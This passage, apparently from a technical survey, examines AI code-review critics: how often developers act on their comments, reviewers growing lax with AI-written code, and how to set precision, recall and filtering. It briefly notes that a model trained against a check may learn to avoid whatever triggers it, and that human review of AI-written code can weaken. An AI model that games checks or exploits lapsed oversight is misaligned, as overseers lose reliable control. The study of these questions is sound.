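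*Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) found nearly the same rate as Copilot's, using a different definition. It studied a review bot at the appliance maker Beko, where developers labelled 73.8% of the bot's comments as resolved. "Resolved" meant that the developer had implemented the suggestion, and separate labels covered faulty comments and suggestions that developers chose not to implement. But the company required a label for every comment, and a developer in a hurry could have picked "resolved" without changing anything. The average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after the bot was introduced, though the trend varied between projects.

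Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI counted code changes instead of labels. They report that authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the AI critic's comments. In a separate comparison, the figure was 53% for code written by people and 46% for code written by Codex. The critic's developers favoured precision over recall, so its comments should be worth acting on more often than those of a noisier critic. Authors also often had Codex make the change, so acting on a comment took little effort.

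*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) reports by far the lowest rates. The study used language models to judge whether later code changes addressed each comment. The changes addressed 0.9% to 19.2% of comments by four AI tools, compared with 60% of comments by people working on the same projects.

| Source | Reviewer | What counts as acting on a comment | Rate |
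|---|---|---|---|
| Cynthia and colleagues | Copilot, Cursor, Codex | Someone marks the discussion as resolved | 72.9%, 67.2%, 54.8% |
| Cihan and colleagues | Beko's review bot | The developer labels the suggestion as implemented | 73.8% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | OpenAI's code reviewer | The author changes the code in response | 52.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | Four AI tools | Later changes deal with at least part of the comment | 0.9% to 19.2% |
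| Sun and colleagues | People | Later changes deal with at least part of the comment | 60.0% |

Sun's rates include comments that make no specific suggestion, such as praise, a summary of the code or advice to test thoroughly. Leaving these out raises the AI tools' rates to between 1% and 25% and the human rate to 75%. The tools were also older, since Sun and colleagues chose them in January 2025. The two with the lowest rates reviewed whole files instead of particular lines, which left developers to work out where the supposed problem was. For one of these two, 97% of comments were about files that nobody changed again before the code was merged, compared with 8% of human comments.

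Even the lowest of these rates would not prove that developers had stopped paying attention. Specific comments from the best of Sun's four tools led to changes 25% of the time. If only a third of those comments were worth acting on and developers ignored the rest, they acted on 75% of the worthwhile ones, the same rate as for specific comments from people. If all of the comments were worth acting on, developers ignored three-quarters of the useful ones. Sun and colleagues did not measure how many comments were right, so their data fit either possibility.

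None of these four studies measured what share of real objections people act on, or whether that share falls after many false ones. Researchers would need to know both to detect alarm fatigue. The studies counted responses across whole projects or companies and did not compare developers who had seen many false alarms with those who had seen few.

### Following the same reviewers over time

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed individual reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate*, but these people were reviewing code written by AI agents, not objections from AI critics. Over seven months in 2025, 400 people wrote 11,429 reviews of such code in public projects. Between the early and late periods of each person's reviews, the share that approved the code rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific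 lines in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth.

Yu and colleagues think reviewers most likely got used to AI-written code and inspected it less. Reviewers in the same projects did not become more lenient with human-written code; its approval rate fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The typical AI-written change did not get smaller either.

However, better AI-written code could produce the same pattern. All four main coding agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely, so the drop in comments suggests less effort. But reviewers who inspected the code just as closely would also write fewer comments if they found fewer faults. The time between a change's submission and its review rose from 3.9 to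 13.5 hours, but this could reflect longer queues and doesn't measure how long reviewers spent reading.

If attention did decline, the reviewers probably relaxed because they had seen a lot of acceptable code, not because of false alarms. That is closer to a growing tendency to treat a critic's silence as a sign that the code is fine. The study makes it plausible that reviewers' habits change within months, but it is not evidence of a cry-wolf effect.

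*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports the same rise in approvals, apparently from the same data, so it does not independently confirm the finding. It also suggests monitoring reviewers by comparing each person's comments with their own earlier ones. A single measure of wording for all reviewers will miss many changes, because some people mostly comment on naming and others on tests.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend in AI-written changes accepted into public projects. In mid-2025, more than half had received no human review. By early 2026, this had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for code written by people. Both trends could be real, because Agarwal's figures cover whether people reviewed a change at all, while Yu's cover what reviewers did once they started. People might now review a larger share of changes,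 but less thoroughly.

Agarwal and colleagues also warn that some trends reverse depending on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of AI-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who asked the AI to write it. Counting that developer as an independent reviewer makes human oversight look much stronger.

### How reviewers can both accept and ignore false alarms

Inattention can lead to opposite results, depending on what happens when the reviewer does nothing. In the Tufano experiment, a developer who skipped a false comment accepted it by leaving it in the review. On GitHub, a comment usually changes nothing until someone acts on it, so a developer who skips it rejects it. Reviewers may therefore seem gullible in one study and dismissive in another even if they are equally inattentive in both.

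The time it takes to check an objection also matters. A reviewer can quickly confirm a misspelled name but may need an hour to rule out a security hole in an unfamiliar library. A reviewer who doesn't have an hour has to guess, and the easiest choice is to accept a fix that looks harmless and takes one click, or to ignore the objection if the fix would mean rewriting half the program. Cynthia and colleagues found that developers acted on 75.5% of comments that included code they could apply directly, compared with 64.6% of other comments.

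High stakes could lead reviewers to check objections carefully, as controllers do, or to accept doubtful ones to protect themselves, like the radiologists who felt legally obliged to follow up false prompts. When nobody will blame a reviewer for missing a nitpick, ignoring a noisy critic saves time at little risk.

Length of exposure probably matters too, but researchers know little about it. Most experiments in which people accepted false objections involved only a few items or sessions, while a developer may see AI comments every working day for years. The translation raters in Zouhar and colleagues' study stayed equally critical throughout, but their task was too short to show what would happen over months.

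At the company that Newman and colleagues studied, only 4% of reviewers who had seen AI comments said they mostly ignored them, and 89% said they had checked whether comments were valid or relevant. Yet 45% said that code authors did not engage with AI comments at least half the time. Code authors may pay less attention than reviewers, or people may describe their own habits more generously than those of others. One developer whose bot had posted too many comments now sifts through its output before anything is posted.

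A reviewer can also have both problems at once. Suppose a critic raises 100 objections, of which 40 are real. A new reviewer reads them all and accepts 90% of the real ones and 20% of the false ones. Some months later, the same reviewer reads only half of the objections, chosen more or less at random.

| Reviewer | Objections read | Real ones accepted | False ones accepted | Real ones missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
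| New | 100 | 36 | 12 | 4 |
| Later, judging as well as before | 50 | 18 | 6 | 22 |
| Later, accepting half of the false ones read | 50 | 18 | 15 | 22 |

The reviewer in the middle row now misses more than half of the real faults, but an auditor who counted only accepted false objections would think this reviewer had improved. The reviewer in the last row has stopped paying attention and also become more gullible, perhaps because both save effort. The auditor can tell these cases apart only by seeding the reviewer's work with both true and false objections.

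A company could test for alarm fatigue by repeating the earlier experiment with a precise and a noisy critic on whole teams, for three months instead of 40 items. It could then switch every team to the more precise critic and repeat the test each month to see how quickly attention recovers. The developer who told Newman and colleagues that people would ignore the review bot was talking about its first versions, so reviewers may be slow to trust a critic again after it improves. Breznitz devoted a chapter to attempts to restore credibility by explaining the causes of false alarms, and a company could give half of its teams such an explanation when it introduces the better critic.

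## Deciding how many false alarms to accept

A critic can usually find more real faults if it also raises more false alarms, so whoever runs it has to choose a balance between precision and recall, called an operating point. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI propose choosing it by weighing the time a correct objection saves against the effort of checking objections and the damage false ones do. The rule is simple, but people disagree about the effort and damage involved, and OpenAI's researchers have taken three positions since 2022.

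### The break-even precision

Let $p$ be the probability that an objection is correct and $S$ the saving if it is. Let $V$ be the cost of checking it, and $F$ the harm it does if it is false. On average, raising the objection is worth

$$p\,S - V - (1-p)\,F$$

This is positive when $p(S+F)$ is greater than $V+F$, or in other words when

$$p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

The right-hand side is the break-even precision. Suppose checking an objection takes 5 minutes, and a false one does another 10 minutes of harm on average. If a bug would take up an hour of someone's time later, the critic should mention it when it is at least 21% sure (15/70). If the bug would take up only 6 minutes, the critic needs to be 94% sure (15/16). A fault that would take up less than the 5 minutes of checking is never worth mentioning, so even a correct remark about a typo can waste more time than it saves.

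The reviewer spends $V$ on every objection, true or false. $F$ covers any further damage from a false one, such as changes to code that was fine. If reviewers rejected every false objection after checking it, $F$ would be zero and the break-even precision for the one-hour bug would fall to 8%. But professional translators left 13% to 25% of planted false error marks unchanged. If code reviewers accepted false objections at the same rate, and each one they accepted wasted an hour, $F$ would average 8 to 15 minutes and the break-even precision would be 19% to 27%.

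$S$ should include only the time saved because of the critic. If reviewers would have found half of these bugs anyway, the average saving drops from 60 minutes to 30, and the break-even precision rises to 38%. $V$ can also be much larger than 5 minutes. In a talk about OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz described thinking that a comment was wrong and discovering only after an hour that it was right. If checking takes an hour, an objection to a one-hour bug saves no time even if it is certain to be right, but an objection to a ten-hour bug is still worth raising if it has an 11% chance of being right.

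Each objection should be at least as likely to be right as the break-even precision, whatever the critic's average. Suppose a critic raises ten objections that are each 90% likely to be right and ten that are each 10% likely, all about one-hour bugs. Its average precision is 50%, far above the 21% break-even. But each weak objection loses 8 minutes on average, so the critic would save more time by leaving those out. To identify them, it needs probability estimates that match how often its objections are right.

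### Where the formula falls short

The formula treats $F$ as fixed, but a false alarm may also make the reviewer less likely to read later objections. If that costs another 20 minutes per false alarm, $F$ rises to 30 and the break-even precision for a one-hour bug rises from 21% to 39%. Nobody has measured this cost for AI critics, and the evidence that false alarms lead people to ignore later ones is mixed.

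Greater precision can also make each remaining false alarm more harmful. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined earlier experiments and found that people more often followed alarms without checking when a larger share of the alarms were true, and checked more often when the aid performed worse. A precise critic therefore probably saves reviewers checking time, but they may believe a larger share of its false alarms. $V$ and $F$ both depend on the critic's precision, so a company can't reuse values measured for one critic on another that is much more or less precise.

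A critic has to estimate how serious a fault is as well as whether it exists, and CriticGPT sometimes exaggerated the severity. A critic that mistakes a six-minute bug for a one-hour bug will mention it with only 21% confidence that it exists, which loses almost 12 minutes on average.

The formula also values each objection separately, but an objection worth raising alone can do harm if the reviewer checks it instead of a better one. For example, a critic might raise ten objections to a program, all about one-hour bugs. Three are 90% likely to be right and seven are 30% likely. All ten pass the 21% test, but the reviewer has time to check only four. If the reviewer picks four at random, those four will include an average of 1.9 real bugs. If the critic shows only its four best objections, the average is 3.0.

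### How the base rate changes the threshold

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on uncertain evidence, gives the same rule in a form that includes the base rate. The theory assumes that flawed and sound work produce overlapping ranges of evidence, so wherever the critic sets its cutoff, it will usually miss some faults and raise some false alarms. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) combines this theory with the economists' practice of weighting each possible result by its probability and value, because researchers usually study the two separately.

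A correct objection gains $S-V$ and a false one loses $V+F$. Let $L$ be how many times likelier the critic's evidence is if the work is flawed than if it is sound, and let $b$ be the base rate. The critic should object when

$$L > \frac{1-b}{b} \times \frac{V+F}{S-V}$$

For one-hour bugs, the last fraction is 15/55, or 0.27. If half of the answers are flawed, the critic should object even when the evidence somewhat favours the answer being sound ($L = 0.27$). If 10% are flawed, the evidence must be at least 2.5 times as likely from a flawed answer as from a sound one, and if 1% are flawed, 27 times. The break-even precision is 21% in all three cases, but the critic needs much stronger evidence to reach it when flawed answers are rare.

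The table applies this to the earlier critic, which flags 80% of flawed answers and 20% of sound ones. It assumes that every fault is worth an hour and that the evidence for flawed and sound answers follows two bell curves of equal width.

| Flawed answers in 1,000 | Net saving with the original cutoff | Real faults flagged with the best cutoff | False flags with the best cutoff | Precision with the best cutoff | Net saving with the best cutoff |
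|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 342 hours | 473 | 236 | 67% | 375 hours |
| 100 | 28 hours | 62 | 76 | 45% | 38 hours |
| 10 | −42 hours | 1.3 | 2.5 | 34% | 0.6 hours |

A critic that saved hundreds of hours on poor work would waste 42 hours on very good work if nobody changed its cutoff. With the best cutoff for very good work, it would do no harm but would hardly be worth running, since it would find only one or two of the ten faults. Precision at the best cutoff also falls as the work improves, even though the cutoff becomes stricter. A company that insisted on 80% precision everywhere would lose useful objections in all three batches.

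Moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In *Better Decisions through Science*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan distinguish methods that make a diagnosis more accurate from those that keep the number of false alarms reasonable relative to the number of true cases found. Better accuracy can reduce both kinds of error. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the whole code base and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms.

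The reviewer also has a threshold for how much evidence to demand before accepting an objection. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) gives the ideal threshold as $(1-p)/p$ when both kinds of mistake are equally bad and $p$ is the aid's precision. If a critic's precision is 80%, the reviewer should accept an objection unless their own evidence is more than four to one against it. If the precision is 31%, the reviewer should accept an objection only if their own evidence favours it by at least 2.2 to one.

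In the studies that Bartlett and McCarley review, people changed their threshold in the right direction, but by too little. Reviewers who did the same would be too suspicious of a precise critic and too trusting of a noisy one. Bartlett and McCarley's own participants judged whether images contained more blue or orange dots, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time, and did far worse than an ideal user of the aid. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, found that performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and the task was hardest. Reviewers may therefore lose some of the benefit of a more precise critic by trusting it too little. They might make better use of written objections, which give reasons they can check.

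### Is an aid below 70% reliability worse than none?

A simpler rule comes from a 2007 review of automation research by the psychologists Wickens and Dixon. Their widely known estimate is that people do worse with an aid than without one if the aid is right less than about 70% of the time. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how Wickens and Dixon reached this estimate and repeats their analysis with stricter methods.

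Wickens and Dixon collected experiments in which people did a task with and without an imperfect aid. The people knew that the aid made mistakes and could see all the information available to it. Rein and colleagues counted 16 studies with 35 comparisons. Each comparison scored 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference, though a few scored 2 or −2. Wickens and Dixon fitted a straight line relating these scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero, where the aid neither helps nor harms, at 70% reliability (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%).

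A small study can score 0 even if the aid made a large difference, because its results may not reach statistical significance. Rein and colleagues instead measured the size of each difference, and removed studies that did not properly compare people with and without the aid. With 34 comparisons from 12 studies, their line crossed zero at 65%. The confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, so this is only weak confirmation, and the data barely narrow down where an aid starts to do harm.

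Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. One appears to be the experiment by Dixon and colleagues in which students watched a gauge while following a moving target. Without these two studies, there would be no crossing point to estimate. The results suggest that poor aids can worsen the performance of people who are busy with something else, but they do not establish a general limit of 65% or 70%.

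A company would learn little about false alarms even from an exact limit, because reliability, unlike precision, counts every correct decision, including the times the aid rightly stays silent. The critic in the table, with its original cutoff, is 80% reliable in all three batches, although its precision falls from 80% to 4%. A critic that never objects would be useless, yet it would be 90% reliable on a batch with 10% flawed answers. Rein and colleagues had the same difficulty with software that predicts aircraft conflicts. The software passed the 65% mark when they counted all the times it was correctly silent and failed when they counted none of them.

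They also looked directly for a minimum precision and found no significant relationship between precision and how much an aid helped. In one visual search experiment, people did much better with an aid even though only 23% of its alerts were true. That is close to the break-even precision for a one-hour bug, but only by coincidence, since the consequences of misses and false alarms were quite different in that experiment.

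### Precision first or recall first?

OpenAI's researchers have favoured different balances between catching flaws and avoiding false alarms, partly because they built critics for different purposes. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues wrote that critiques can help labelers without always being valid, although too many invalid ones would waste their time. Their critiques of summaries were short, and labelers given eight of them took only slightly longer than labelers given none, mostly because they wrote more critiques themselves. If checking a critique takes half a minute, finding a real flaw is worth ten minutes, and false objections do no other harm ($F = 0$), the break-even precision is only 5%. The assumption that $F$ is close to zero is weak, since labelers with critiques also listed more invalid faults.

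In 2024, McAleese and colleagues found that models which invented bugs more often were also more likely to catch real ones, but they declined to say which balance was best. To learn which balance produces the best chatbot, they would have had to collect separate training data with critics set to each balance and train a chatbot on each set, which they considered too expensive. They therefore built a critic whose balance they could adjust later. Their caution was reasonable, because an hour of a programmer's time has a known price, but the harm from an unfair rating depends on what the chatbot learns from it. The cheaper test with small reward models would also work here, using ratings made with the critic at two or three different settings.

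By December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues had prioritized precision in a critic that comments on people's code. They argue that safeguards often fail because they are too inconvenient to use. For example, a critic that finds 80% of the faults but is switched off by half of the teams finds 40% overall, while one that finds 60% and stays in use by 90% of the teams finds 54%. This is the best argument for precision, and it holds even if reviewers never believe a false objection. But Trębacz and colleagues do not report a trial that gave some teams a noisier critic, and they call the balance they chose an "opinionated guess".

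They recommend the opposite priority for automated checks used in training a model to write code. Nobody has to read these checks' objections, so $V$ is almost zero. The checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas a critic in everyday use often has to guess what the programmer wanted.

Suppose a model in training earns a point whenever a check finds no fault in its program. A sensitive check catches 95% of flawed programs but also rejects 20% of sound ones. Sound programs then earn a point 80% of the time and flawed ones 5%, a gap of 75 percentage points. A cautious check catches half of flawed programs and rejects only 1% of sound ones, so the gap is 49 points (99% against 50%). If 10% of programs are flawed, the sensitive check's precision is only 35%, compared with 85% for the cautious one, but the sensitive check rewards correct code more clearly.

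This works only if the false alarms are spread fairly evenly, since otherwise the model will learn to avoid whatever triggers them. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model trained too hard to pass a check might become overly cautious or write in a style that frustrates users. They therefore advise against using the same critic both to train models and to review people's code.

Critique-assisted labelling falls between these two uses, because people read the objections but their ratings become training data. An over-sensitive critic can do more harm here than in an automated check if labelers believe false objections and add new mistakes, but it may do less if careful labelers discard those objections before rating. The result depends on how well the labelers filter, so the company should measure their filtering before copying the settings of a code reviewer or a training check.

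### When missing a fault would be a catastrophe

The case for favoring recall is strongest when a missed fault could kill people or expose millions of passwords. If a missed fault would take 1,000 hours of work to repair and the other figures stay the same, the break-even precision is 0.025%, or one real fault in about 4,000 objections. Many catastrophes would take far more work than that to repair, and some can't be undone.

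But at that precision, a reviewer would have to spend about 330 hours checking objections to find each real fault. Few people would check the three-thousandth objection as carefully as the first, and the critic saves nothing if the reviewer dismisses the one that is real. The formula assumes careful checking, and that assumption would no longer hold at the setting the formula gives.

A better approach is to accept more false alarms only where a miss would be disastrous. In the talk, Trębacz said that different code bases carry different risks and need different levels of scrutiny. A company might accept 5% precision for warnings about its payment system and have a separate team check them, but require 60% for comments on an internal tool. Using a separate team would also keep weak security warnings from crowding out the comments that ordinary reviewers need.

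Favouring precision has another drawback if reviewers take the critic's silence as a sign that the work is sound. The formula assigns no effect to an objection the critic withholds, but readers in the British breast screening experiment found far fewer of the cancers the AI had missed than they did when reading alone. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams could treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety. If silence makes reviewers miss an extra fifth of the one-hour bugs the critic doesn't report, each real objection it withholds loses another 12 minutes on average, and the break-even precision falls from 21% to 18%. This adjustment is small for ordinary bugs, but the extra loss grows in proportion to the damage a missed fault would do.

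## Setting the balance when the critic writes its critique

After deciding how many false alarms to accept, a team has to adjust the critic to match. Retraining it for every change would be slow, so most methods act at decoding time, when the trained model generates its text, or check the objections afterwards. Some of these methods only move the critic's cutoff for raising an objection, which trades false alarms against missed problems, while others make the critic more accurate.

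To tell whether a new filter improves the critic or only makes it more cautious, an auditor can first run the old critic at several settings. Suppose the old critic's precision is 70% at 40% recall, 55% at 60% recall, and 40% at 80% recall. A filter that gives 65% precision at 60% recall is an improvement. One that gives 65% precision at 45% recall has only made the critic more cautious, because the old critic could have done about as well at a stricter setting.

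### Force Sampling Beam Search

McAleese and colleagues made CriticGPT's balance adjustable with a procedure they call Force Sampling Beam Search. It depends on the format of the critiques, in which CriticGPT quotes a passage of the answer (a "highlight") and then comments on what is wrong with it. It also uses a reward model that predicts how good contractors would consider a critique overall. The search works as follows:

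1. The program starts the critique with the marker that opens a highlight, so the model has to quote something and comment on it. The model generates four different continuations.
2. The reward model scores all four, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program deletes the end marker from both, along with any last paragraph that has no highlight, and adds a new opening marker. The model now has to raise another point where it might have stopped. It generates four continuations of each critique.
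4. The program again keeps the best two, and continues in this way until it has completed four rounds.
5. From all the critiques generated in all rounds, the program picks the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward-model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of highlights}$$

The first round produces four critiques and each of the other three produces eight, for a total of 28. Changing the length modifier, $\lambda$, changes the balance. The table shows the effect of $\lambda$ on three invented critiques of one program.

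| Critique | Highlights | Score | Total with λ = 0 | Total with λ = 0.2 | Total with λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 1.0 | **1.0** | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Middle | 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | **1.5** | 2.3 |
| Long | 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | **2.5** |

The modifier $\lambda$ is the most score that the program will give up for one more highlight. Going from two highlights to four lowers the score by 0.15 points per highlight, and going from four to six lowers it by 0.30. The program therefore picks the critique with two highlights when $\lambda$ is below 0.15, the one with four when $\lambda$ is between 0.15 and 0.30, and the one with six when $\lambda$ is above 0.30.

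The same modifier can give critiques of different lengths for different programs. If a program had six obvious bugs, the long critique might score 0.9 and win even with $\lambda = 0.2$. If the long critique's extra comments were all weak, the short one would win. This is an advantage over telling a critic to raise exactly four objections every time.

However, all 28 critiques contain at least one highlight, so the search can't return an empty critique, even for a flawless program. To avoid these false alarms, a company could show a critique only if its score is high enough. McAleese and colleagues found some support for this in ChatGPT's training data, where prioritizing answers with high-scoring critiques turned up more problems and fewer hallucinations.

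A model that only predicts whether a program has a bug would be a riskier way to decide which programs to critique. McAleese and colleagues trained several such models. In the 10% of cases where the largest one was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time, so skipping those programs would have lost valid objections.

### The trade-off curve

McAleese and colleagues chose four values of $\lambda$ so that CriticGPT's critiques averaged two, three, four and five highlights, with four highlights as the standard setting. On programs with naturally occurring bugs, the longer critiques were more comprehensive but made more spurious claims. The values of $\lambda$ depend on this reward model's scale, so anyone who changes the reward model has to choose new ones.

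The same search made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive but never highly precise. ChatGPT tended to write longer critiques, averaging four to seven highlights across its four settings, so even its shortest setting produced critiques as long as those from CriticGPT's standard setting. Precision probably stayed low because a search can only choose among the critiques a model generates, and ChatGPT generated too few that were short and accurate.

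Training changed the critiques that the search chose from. Even without the search, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on these bugs than a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training. But it was also cautious and sometimes less comprehensive than the fully trained ChatGPT, so forcing it to continue was useful. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques did better than any setting of the search, but the editing took them time.

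### Showing fewer critiques

A simpler method is to generate several critiques and vary how many each reviewer sees. Saunders and colleagues tried this early in their work on summaries. Labelers found an average of 0.74 flaws without help, 1.06 when they saw four critiques and 1.31 when they saw eight. They took an average of 6.3, 5.8 and 6.3 minutes respectively, and the differences are small enough to be chance. More critiques helped labelers list more flaws, but these figures don't measure how many of the additional flaws were valid.

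Saunders and colleagues also trained their model to estimate the probability that a person would find a critique valid and helpful. They published ten randomly chosen answers with 70 critiques, the model's estimates and a person's verdicts. Applying different cutoffs to these critiques gives a small trade-off curve:

| Critiques shown | Number | Marked helpful by a person | Precision | Share of helpful critiques kept |
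|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70 | 39 | 56% | 100% |
| Estimate of at least 0.5 | 34 | 25 | 74% | 64% |
| Estimate of at least 0.8 | 13 | 11 | 85% | 28% |

The sample is only ten answers, and the verdicts are inconsistent. Four critiques said that one answer should mention the "Transitioners", and the person marked one helpful and three unhelpful, perhaps because they were repetitive. The strictest cutoff also favors trivial objections. Five of the 11 helpful critiques it keeps say that a summary of a woman's family should name her four children. Saunders and colleagues suspected that their score favored nitpicks over severe flaws, which makes sense because a small omission is easy to confirm. A cutoff based only on whether an objection is true can therefore remove false objections but leave trivial ones as a larger share of the rest.

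### Asking for only certain and critical faults

With newer models, an instruction may be enough to set the balance. Trębacz and colleagues adjust OpenAI's code reviewer with instructions that range from reporting only the most critical and certain faults to sharing as many findings as possible. Asking for only the most critical and certain faults gives higher precision, while asking for as many findings as possible gives higher recall. In her talk, Trębacz called the number of reported issues the "most basic knob". This method doesn't require a reward model, and each project can write its own instructions.

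Methods that set the balance when the critic writes its critique depend on its ability to judge how certain and serious its objections are. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had AI models review 30 Korean-language programs, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. When the reviewing model was not the one that wrote the work, it labeled 70.0% of its correct findings "major" or "critical", but also 54.7% of its false ones. If 30% of a critic's findings were correct, keeping only those with these labels would raise precision from 30% to 35% and lose three in ten correct findings. The labels may be somewhat better than this suggests, because Song counted a finding as false if it matched no planted error, even if it described another real fault.

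Instructions can also change the balance unintentionally. In Farrag's study, asking models to explain their verdict raised the share of correct programs they rejected by 3.4 percentage points, and also asking for a fix added another 1.9 points. The share of flawed programs they accepted barely changed, from 1.0% to 0.8%. With the corrected labels, asking for both an explanation and a fix raised false rejections from 3.7% to 5.9%.

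The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. When the models gave only a verdict, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 1.9% of the programs labeled correct and GPT-6 Luna rejected 24.8%. GLM still rejected most flawed programs. The six models accepted an average of only 1.0% of them, so GLM accepted at most about 6%. A company should compare models before spending much time on the wording of its prompt.

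### Giving the critic more information and time

Instructions can't replace access to the rest of the code. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), most false alarms from AI code reviewers came from missing context or unfamiliarity with a project's conventions. This helps explain why OpenAI's reviewer found more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms once it could read the whole code base and run code. Trębacz and colleagues report that training the reviewer specifically for code review improved it further. Given only the changed lines and a default prompt, GPT-5 found many important faults but also raised many false alarms.

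Trębacz and colleagues also varied the reviewer's inference budget, or how much text it could generate. They tested the reviewer on faults that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. Even with a small fraction of the budget used to write the code, the reviewer caught a large share of the severe faults. They reported that a larger budget mostly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence more accurate.

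The evidence for fewer false alarms is weaker than the evidence on recall. The charts show only recall, and the test could not determine whether new objections were correct. Recall fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code as the budget shrank, so a company that wants to save money with a smaller budget should test it on both kinds of code.

### Filtering objections with a second model

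A company can also let the critic object freely and have a second model remove the false alarms. This filter can't add faults that the critic missed. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about language models that screen warnings from static analyzers, programs that look for bugs without running the code. The best of these filters judged 93% to 94% of warnings correctly.

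If a filter keeps a share $k_r$ of the real objections and a share $k_f$ of the false ones, it changes precision from $p$ to $p'$ as follows:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{k_r}{k_f}$$

Suppose a critic raises 100 objections, of which 40 are real, and the filter keeps 90% of the real ones and 30% of the false ones. Then 36 real and 18 false objections remain, and precision rises from 40% to 67%.

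*BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. One model checks code against 219 rules, and a second filters its objections by answering yes or no to each. The team had first tried to stop the first model from inventing faults with better training examples and reinforcement learning, but this was not enough. The second model gives its answer before its reasons, so the system can act on the first word. Precision peaked at 75.0%.

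ByteDance's filter is meant to catch invented faults and factual errors, so the team handles trivial objections differently. It tracks how often developers later change the lines the critic flagged, and drops rules whose comments are usually correct but rarely lead to changes. Developers changed the flagged code after 27.6% of comments about null pointers, which can crash a program, but after 5.9% of comments about variable naming conventions. Dropping a whole rule also removes the occasional comment that matters.

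A badly chosen filter can do more harm than good. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested a critic on past code changes that had caused losses at the video company Kuaishou. The critic rated each of its comments from 1 to 7 on whether it was a nitpick, whether the problem was fake and how serious the problem was. In some runs, the same model then reread the code and rated the remaining comments again as a final check. The paper's percentages correspond to 45 known bugs.

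| Model | Known bugs reported without the final check | With it | Share of false alarms without the final check | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 12 | 12 | 91% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 14 | 9 | 88% | 75% |
| Qwen2 | 18 | 12 | 91% | 91% |
| Command R+ | 9 | 2 | 93% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 9 | 1 | 84% | 37% |

Only Mistral's check clearly helped, removing some false alarms without losing a bug. Qwen2's check lost a third of the bugs and removed almost no false alarms, and the smaller Llama model rejected nearly everything. These models are old and 45 bugs is a small sample, but the results show why an auditor should measure how many real objections a filter removes as well as how many false ones. Lu and colleagues also found that a strong checker paired with a smaller critic could match or beat a system that used the same model throughout.

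### Looking for agreement between reviews

The same model can raise different objections each time it reviews the same work. A company can therefore run several reviews and report either everything that any of them found or only what several agree on. Suppose one review has a 60% chance of reporting a particular real fault and a 20% chance of raising a particular spurious objection. If three reviews are independent, the chances become:

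| What the company reports | Real fault | Spurious objection |
|---|---|---|
| Findings of a single review | 60% | 20% |
| Findings of any of three reviews | 94% | 49% |
| Findings of at least two of three | 65% | 10% |
| Findings of all three | 22% | 1% |

Requiring two of three reviews to agree improves both figures. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) instead counts a fault if any review reports it, because it aims to measure the most a model can find. It gives the false-alarm rate next to each recall figure. It also cites a gain of up to 43.67% in F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, from having another model merge several reviews into one. *SWR-Bench* reports that several reviews from a small model, once merged, can match or beat a single review from a larger one.

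Voting can discard subtle but real faults, and the averages don't show this loss. If only one review in five reports such a fault, it has the same 10% chance of surviving the two-of-three rule as the spurious objection. The rule therefore favors obvious faults, which the human reviewer may have noticed anyway.

Reviews by the same model are not fully independent. In Song's experiment, two sessions with the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, compared with 37% to 46% for sessions with different models. Two reviews by the model that had written the work found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than this mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Precision fell from 26% on the first pass to 21% on a second pass in the same conversation. These results are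 tentative because Song could not verify some of the same-model records and used an unaudited program to match findings to errors.

### Checking objections by running the code

Running code can settle some objections. To check the objection about `/safedir`, a test could create the file `/safedir_private/passwords` and try to open it with the function. If the function opens the file, the objection is correct. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) describes how to turn a written comment into such a test. A language model writes a test that should fail on the original code and pass on the corrected version. If the test doesn't do both, the model gets the error messages and tries again. This method needs a corrected version, and a critic's objection includes one only if the critic also proposes a fix.

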